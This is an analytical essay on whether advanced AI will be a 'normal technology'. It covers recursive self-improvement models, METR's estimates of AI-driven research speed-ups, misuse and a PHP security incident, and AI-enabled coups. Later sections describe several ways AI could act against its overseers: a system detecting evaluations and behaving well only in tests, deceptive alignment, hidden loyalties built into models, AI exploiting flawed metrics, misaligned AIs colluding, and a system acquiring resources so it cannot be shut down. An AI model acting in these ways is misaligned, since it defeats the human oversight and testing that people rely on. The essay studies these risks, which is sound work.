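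Byrnes could answer that the radiology programs were narrow tools that read scans but could not do the rest of a radiologist's job. Strong AGI, by definition, could do nearly all of the job's cognitive work. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides use "AGI" to mean different things. Unlike strong AGI, the system that Narayanan and Kapoor imagine in *AGI is not a milestone* cannot learn new skills from experience. Some months later, in a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

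Byrnes's comparison with an immigrant can be taken further, because skilled immigrants do not all start work at the same speed. A programmer can be useful within weeks of arriving, while a surgeon, however good, may wait years for a licence because the receiving country requires its own proof of competence. The same would presumably be true of strong AGI, which could spread very quickly through computer work that needs no licence, and much more slowly through medicine, law and anything that requires a building permit. AI companies would be among the first to use it, since they write software, need no regulator's approval to use their own models, and know best what those models can do.

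## Could AI speed up its own development?

Electricity helped researchers by lighting laboratories and powering instruments, but people still had to design better generators themselves. AI might do the research that produces better AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. People who want governments to prepare for a harder scenario see this as the main difference between AI and earlier general-purpose technologies. If the loop got faster with each round, it could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes many years' worth of progress in a few months. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project calls this the key point of disagreement between the two sides.

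### Good's argument and what it left out

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that AI could speed up its own development. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought this would certainly lead to an "intelligence explosion".

But improvements may get harder to find. If a new machine is twice as good at research and the next improvement takes four times as much work, progress slows. Economists who study growth have modelled the same problem for ideas in general, and Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others at the research organisation Forethought have adapted those models to AI.

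Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces better AI. Davidson mainly asks whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate when computing power stays fixed.

### A simple model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then

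growth rate of *A* = *A*^(−*b*) × *R*^*l*

where *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find and *l* measures the return to effort. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent if effort stays the same. With *l* = 0.6, doubling effort raises the growth rate by about 52 percent. It does not double the rate, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work.

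When people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI does all the research instead, so that *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*l* − *b*). Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*l* − *b*), so growth speeds up only if *l* is greater than *b*. The table is based on *b* = 0.5 and an assumed first doubling time of one year.

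| Return to effort (*l*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | The same | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | 27.9 years |

In the top row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that *A* would become infinite after about 15 years. No real technology can do that, so the model must stop applying before then.

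Growth keeps accelerating only if *l* > *b*, but automating AI research could also cause a large one-time jump in the pace of progress. Suppose *l* is only 0.4, and that handing research over to AI immediately multiplies effort by ten. The growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and the next doubling takes five months instead of a year. Each later doubling takes longer, but progress doesn't slow to its old pace until the software is 10,000 times better. Davidson also argues, without using these numbers, that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it did not keep accelerating. A government would have to cope with that jump whether or not an explosion followed.

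### Scarce chips, slow experiments and weak links

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research.

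These weights make an intelligence explosion much harder. If *R* combines labour and compute in this way and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour raises *R* by only 46 percent. The loop then speeds up only if 0.55 × *l* is greater than *b*. With *l* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, 0.55 × *l* is 0.33, so the loop in the table's top row would slow down, with each doubling taking about an eighth longer than the last.

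However, AI labour may grow faster than *A*, which would have the opposite effect. A given improvement in AI now seems to add more research labour than Davidson used to expect, and he considers the recent evidence strongest on this part of the loop. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs. If so, AI could not find them by running many small experiments, and progress would depend on building more data centres.

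Experiments also take time. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong. Even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result, though better methods might shorten the run or make it unnecessary.

The weak-link rule limits how much a laboratory gains when AI can do only part of its work. Suppose AI can do 90 days' worth of a 100-day project. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the gain is at most tenfold. In general, if AI can do a share *p* of the work, the gain is at most 1/(1 − *p*). A commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this rule to programming. If half the work is not coding, and coding cannot substitute for it, even unlimited coding speed can only double output.

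The maximum speedup rises steeply as the automated share of research approaches 100 percent. At 99 percent it is a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating all the earlier ones. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with modest results and then speed up suddenly.

Deciding what to aim at may be one such last task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research suits current models because they can check their own results. Researchers can automatically measure how well a new model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the difficulty is finding a measure AI cannot game. Patel replies that past breakthroughs improved many measures at once. The transformer, for example,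 began as a way to improve translation and turned out to work for text and images in general. That is a good reason to think researchers can recognise a breakthrough, but AI might still exploit the flaws in any measure it spent months trying to improve.

### Estimating the ratio of *l* to *b*

Growth accelerates in the simple model if *l*/*b* is greater than 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past data. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *l*/*b* equals the number of times software doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled.

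Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) helps estimate the top half of this fraction. They trained small language models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these made training about 44 times more efficient, which is five and a half doublings. On these figures, *l*/*b* is greater than 1 if research effort grew less than 44-fold. If compute stays fixed and the weights above are right, *l*/*b* has to be greater than about 1.8, which would require effort to have grown less than eightfold.

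Eightfold growth seems low for an industry that expanded as fast as AI did in those years, so the calculation gives some support to doubts that AI could cause an explosion without more chips. But the calculation is very rough, because Patel and Han's models were small and they measured only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the gains from that stage were large, the ratio would be higher. Davidson, after reviewing the evidence from late 2026, concluded that it "could still go either way".

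### Measured speed-ups inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

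Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

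Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more compute to train them and because they find better methods. If each normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
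2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and companies add no extra compute for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but the agreement is weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately.

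Tadepalli challenges the assumption about experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50 percent. The estimate relies on an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and data on the company's actual use of compute could settle the question.

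AI may not have caused the acceleration at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running page of notes by a pseudonymous writer, responded to METR's findings by comparing individual companies' public scores. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that increase. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, possibly because it adopted the same training method later.

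When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times, about what one would expect if Anthropic had been partly catching up. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, based on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

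Other company figures show how much AI is used for research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the weak-link rule would limit the speedup to 1.35 times. So if AI did double the pace, most of the gain must have come from helping people with work they still lead. Spending on agents is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure what researchers get out of them.

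Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's abilities come mainly from training a system to predict a very large body of data, so the best way to follow progress is to measure how well it predicts.

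The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model reads text unseen in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 percent for the first of these models to 47 percent for the last.

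METR then fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.15, the gap between GPT-4 and the mathematical model, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

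This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because models with similar loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same criticism of loss as a measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's curve, which falls over time too. Pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the products built on it improved a great deal.

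There may also be problems with the measurements. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that it used a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The change in tokens could distort the flat part of the record, but it would not by itself explain the drop in 2026, which Mowshowitz doubts is an artefact.

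Even if the acceleration is real, AI need not have caused it. The LessWrong writer gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model from around March 2026, just when the curve turned downward, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw treats this as the leading explanation, and it probably is, because it accounts for the timing without assuming that AI did any of the research. If it is right, the steep decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

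Pachocki expects more progress. OpenAI's post suggests that AI could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. It also suggests that further transformative abilities will appear as loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. These are a company's forecasts about its own technology, and the historical curve does not establish either one.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

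In November 2026 several well-informed people published forecasts. They disagree mainly about how likely the loop is to accelerate without more compute.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
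| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | A one in three chance within a year of AI able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence (AI better than the best people at nearly everything) was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects it sooner, largely because AI has been solving well-defined problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits this ability even better, because companies care mainly about whether a new training method works and much less about why. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. The forecast depends on AI becoming very good at AI research and then using that skill to fix its other weaknesses.

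In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil doubts the software loop, a scenario in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because there is too little evidence for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research in 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

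Erdil and Kokotajlo both think even the lower probability justifies serious preparation. A planner can agree without settling their dispute, since governments routinely prepare for disasters much less likely than one in five.

The agreement among the more alarmed forecasters should not count for much on its own, because they draw on the same evidence and on each other. For example, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team helped Patel research and write the essay. Christiano's figure, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is conditional on companies continuing at full speed.

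### Would faster research mean faster change?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research may have limits that adding researchers cannot remove. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and an analysis of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. They expect AI to do a gradually growing share of the research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

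The AI Futures Project replies that its own forecast is gradual too, since exponential growth can be very fast without any sudden jumps. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. This seems right, and it means that governments could infer little about how much time they have from the absence of a dramatic moment.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on limits outside the laboratory, such as slow diffusion, which they think would remain even if research sped up. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously but that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

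Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement as a possible exception. A footnote to the joint essay in Asterisk quotes their admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is "more likely" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan likewise stands by the framework "unless and until" something like that breaks the pattern.

The AI Futures Project thinks the outside limits would also give way, because a superintelligent AI could help companies persuade officials to cut red tape. That may be true of some permits and procurement rules, but it is a guess about how institutions would respond to a kind of AI that nobody has dealt with yet. METR's findings cannot show whether this is right, because they cover how fast Anthropic's models improve at well-specified tasks. Even if that rate has doubled, hospitals and law firms may not be changing twice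 as fast.

Much of the progress METR measured was in models Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change in pace. A self-improvement loop could therefore produce very capable AI inside a company while surveys of AI use outside it showed nothing unusual.

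## Could AI do serious harm before it has spread widely?

Slow diffusion protects a society only from harms that grow with the number of users. If AI puts translators out of work, the damage builds up as firms adopt it, and a government can see it coming. But a single user can be enough to cause other harms. Nuclear weapons never spread beyond a handful of states, yet they changed warfare within days of their first use.

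A small change in what individuals can do may also matter more than it seems. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some destructive act and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 percent. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, nearly every attempt still fails, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 63 percent.

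Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They made this point in a 2026 follow-up to their normal technology essay, published by Knight Columbia, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had praised the original essay and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly because AI can develop abilities that its makers did not expect.

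### Misuse, and whether attackers or defenders gain more

If attackers can act immediately, the danger depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Contests between attack and defence are common in the history of technology. Thompson mentions guns and armour, locks and lockpicks, and computer viruses and antivirus software, all of which reached a new equilibrium without destroying the world.

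Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can gain the advantage in computer security because they have done so before. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone can download fuzzers, but defenders have gained the most because they know their own systems better and can test them before an attacker does. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools for the same purpose.

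When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. In their Knight Columbia essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say AI might give attackers the advantage again, which would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", uses the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. A thief's request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model as a marketer's, because each step of the attack looks innocent by itself. They conclude that the main defences have to be in email filters, browsers, operating systems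 and staff training.

This seems right about phishing, but it is awkward for the normal technology view, because thousands of organisations have to install those defences even when an attack doesn't require AI to have spread widely.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. In 2024 an outside audit drew attention to a flaw in it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the small security team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

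In 2026 researchers re-examined PHP's code with AI tools. On 11 August the security firm Calif reported two flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. When several teams can find a flaw within months of each other, attackers probably can too. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, notes that Amazon detected some attacks before the flaws became public, so a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

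The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, spent ten weeks preparing a fix and privately getting it to the largest web hosts. In the last two days, rumours appeared on social media and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The foundation also accuses another firm, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

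The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japan's banks had gone offline anyway. By 26 October attackers had broken into some systems, but SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, indicates that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

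Later reports described serious attacks on a small number of targets:

- Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a campaign that the security firm Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed these to 240 targets and broke into 24. Two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated environment, and the attackers concentrated on those. Dream found signs that they had used both American and Chinese AI tools.
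- Attackers obtained password data from a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).
- Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that attackers had taken over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular website software. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

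The case gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan. Defenders used AI to recognise the danger, coordinated a repair and avoided a disaster without anyone restricting the AI tools. Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held, despite the leaks, and probably saved many servers.

But Whittaker also thinks "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers mostly had to tailor their methods to each kind of target, which takes skill and time. AI may soon make this kind of work easier and faster. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security field overreacted. It is hard to tell, since the frantic response may be why so little happened.

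The danger has not ended. The foundation no longer supports older versions of PHP, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same attack route.

### When slow diffusion helps the attacker

A simple model shows why unpatched systems matter so much. Suppose half of all vulnerable systems never get a fix, as Talos suggests, and the owners of the others install it after an average of *d* days. If they are equally likely to do so on any given day, the share still exposed after *t* days is

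0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−*t*/*d*)

The table shows how many systems an attacker would find exposed, using invented figures for how long it takes to build a working attack after the fix comes out.

| Attack ready after | Exposed if owners take 10 days on average | Exposed if owners take 2 days on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 52% | 50% |
| 10 days | 68% | 50% |
| 1 day | 95% | 80% |

In the model, if AI cuts the attacker's work from 30 days to one, the exposed share nearly doubles when owners are slow to patch. Faster patching lowers that share, but not below half, because half the owners never patch. The model leaves out the head start that large hosts had in the PHP case, where they received the fix before everyone else, including schools with old servers and no security staff.

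AI may also find flaws faster than people can repair them. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation says bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same. AI could write more of the repairs, but work on the 2024 flaw stalled because the engineers could not agree on which software they were willing to break. AI may not make that kind of decision much quicker.

### Biological weapons

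Biological attacks take time to prepare. In their Knight Columbia essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make dangerous information easier to get, but point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. Each of these requirements gives defenders a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track who has access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

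The argument resembles their case that AI will spread slowly through ordinary business, where tacit knowledge also holds it back. It is probably more reassuring for biology than for computer security, because planning a laboratory procedure faster doesn't shorten the procedure itself. In the earlier arithmetic, screening lowers each attacker's chance of success, which can offset some of the risk AI adds.

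Physical obstacles slow some attackers much more than others, so they are a limited safeguard against early harm from AI. An amateur lacks equipment and training, but a state weapons programme has both, and a few trained individuals may too. AI might also give novices some of the practical advice they would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. How much this helps has to be tested, and the answer could change with each generation of models.

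Recovery is also harder in biology than in computing. The owner of a hacked server can often restore it from a backup, but nobody can recall an infectious disease once it is spreading. Computer attacks may come sooner and more often, but a society can learn from them. A few failures in biology might do far more harm in total.

### A few powerful users

Governments, armed forces and AI companies can obtain the best models early, and unlike criminal attackers, they do not have to hide. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says its case for AI's importance rests mostly on these three groups.

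The project predicts that self-improvement will give AI companies far more capable systems than anyone else has, and it raises concerns about officials who let a chatbot shape policy. Its knowledge of military use is more limited, but it notes that armed forces now depend on civilian firms such as OpenAI and Google for the most advanced AI. It predicts that this dependence will make governments reluctant to control those firms, even when control would be wise.

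Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI because, they say, the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The AI Futures Project welcomes their honesty but replies that armed forces are central to arms races, so an account that omits them cannot show that such races are manageable.

The omission matters because their reassurance about arms races depends on whom unsafe AI harms. They argue that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, neglected safety while the harm fell on other people, and that regulation ended this by making the companies pay for it. They expect less of a race among countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

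But a weapon is meant to harm someone else. A government that fears its rival will deploy AI first may accept a large risk of accidents, and it may keep those accidents secret, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. The comparison with nuclear power therefore has little bearing on military AI. The essay is about ordinary deployment, so it can reasonably exclude armed forces, but a government that used it to assess its overall risk would be leaving out one of the most important users of AI.

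AI could also help someone seize power at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought start from the fact that anyone who tries to take over a country needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. They describe three ways in which advanced AI might remove this check:

- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
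- Someone at an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or armed forces later adopt.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is much better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and uses it to gain power.

Slow diffusion would reduce some of these risks. AI cannot replace an army until the army has bought many machines that AI can operate, and a hidden loyalty is useless until the system is in an important position. Both take years of procurement, during which legislatures and courts could object. But the danger from one group having sole access to an exceptional system does not depend on AI spreading widely. Slow diffusion might even increase that danger, because the gap between those who have advanced AI and everyone else would last longer.

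No one has yet used AI to take over a country, so the argument rests on the history of coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also list concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of normal AI, and they treat these as more important than runaway machines. The two camps differ mainly over whether such power would build up slowly enough for ordinary politics to resist it.

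### AI that acts against its developers' intent

A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, whereas in misuse or a coup the AI does what somebody wants. In the classic thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources so that it can make more.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the example ignores how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones, so one without common sense should fail long before it has much power.

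An organisation can limit what a capable system can do by giving it access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

Electricity became safer through trial and error. Bad wiring started fires and killed workers, and engineers, insurers and governments responded with better insulation, fuses and building codes. Each accident was terrible for those involved, but the rest of society was still able to learn from it.

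### Where trial and error could fail

The AI Futures Project replies that companies do not always test AI in low-stakes settings first. In July 2025, the owners of the social network X released an untested update to its built-in chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. They briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

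The incident is good evidence against the idea that caution is automatic, but weaker evidence against trial and error, because people noticed the failure almost at once and the company could switch the chatbot off. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar case in their essay. Microsoft's developers apparently did not expect people to have long conversations with their early Bing chatbot, and it behaved bizarrely when they did. That failure was also embarrassing and easy to correct.

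The AI Futures Project is more concerned with a failure that nobody could correct. Suppose an AI system had enough access to computers, money or weapons to stop people from shutting it down. Its developers might have learned a great deal from weaker systems' mistakes, but they would not have seen how this system behaves once it no longer needs to obey. The project fears that people will get "exactly one chance" to handle this risk.

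Testing a system in small matters might not help, because it might behave differently in large ones. In deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims during testing but acts differently once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. In 2025 they noted that researchers had already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and that safety evaluations routinely look for it. They add that developers have advantages over a deceptive system, since they can examine its internal workings and use other AI to help detect deception.

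Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that some of their models recognise at least some tests and occasionally mention this in their written reasoning. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the models have hidden aims. A model may detect a test because the situation is contrived, and behave just as well outside it.

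Testing is much weaker if a system can tell tests from real work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary situations. If it cannot recognise tests, its chance of passing 100 of them is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, so developers will almost certainly catch it. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.5 percent of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to 61 percent. Developers can respond with more tests, more realistic ones, or close monitoring after release. These measures catch fairly common misbehaviour, but they are much less useful if a system misbehaves only in a rare situation that no test can safely reproduce, such as having real control over a weapon.

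Tests can give misleading results even when a system isn't deceptive. Epic's sepsis tool did well in tests and badly in hospitals, but hospitals could measure the error and stop using the tool. With a more powerful system, the same kind of gap between testing and use could cause serious harm before anyone had measured it.

The AI Futures Project compares a hacker with a foreign intelligence service to explain why ordinary safeguards might not be enough. Good passwords and spam filters stop most hackers, but an agency guarding against foreign spies also needs to know whether its own staff are loyal. The project agrees that monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people time to find better methods. It doubts that these measures would work against a system far more capable than the people who designed them.

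The offence-defence balance gives little reassurance here either, because defenders can use AI against attackers only if they can trust it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. This is fiction written to illustrate a danger, and defence might still work if some AI systems were trustworthy. But the history of fuzzers and antivirus software does not test whether defenders can trust their AI, because those tools had no aims of their own.

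Known failures of this kind have so far been correctable, and the case for an uncorrectable one depends on abilities that AI may or may not acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call the risk speculative. Their reply is most convincing for a hospital or a bank, which is regulated, faces liability and has good reason to be wary of a new supplier. It is less convincing for an AI company that uses its newest model in its own research. Such a company is both supplier and customer, faces pressure from competitors to move quickly, and can give the model important work before anyone outside has had a chance to test it.

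## Can governments adapt to AI at their usual speed?

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has caused trouble. This works if they can notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it before the harm becomes irreversible. They had ample time to do this with electricity. They may not with AI, and some governments have begun to plan for that.

### How much time there is

Suppose a harm doubles at regular intervals and becomes irreversible once it is 100 times as large as when people could first see it. A government then has about 6.6 doublings in which to act, since log₂(100) ≈ 6.6. The last column of the table shows how much more time the government would have if it could notice the harm when it was a tenth as large.

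| Harm doubles every | Time to act | Time gained by noticing earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |
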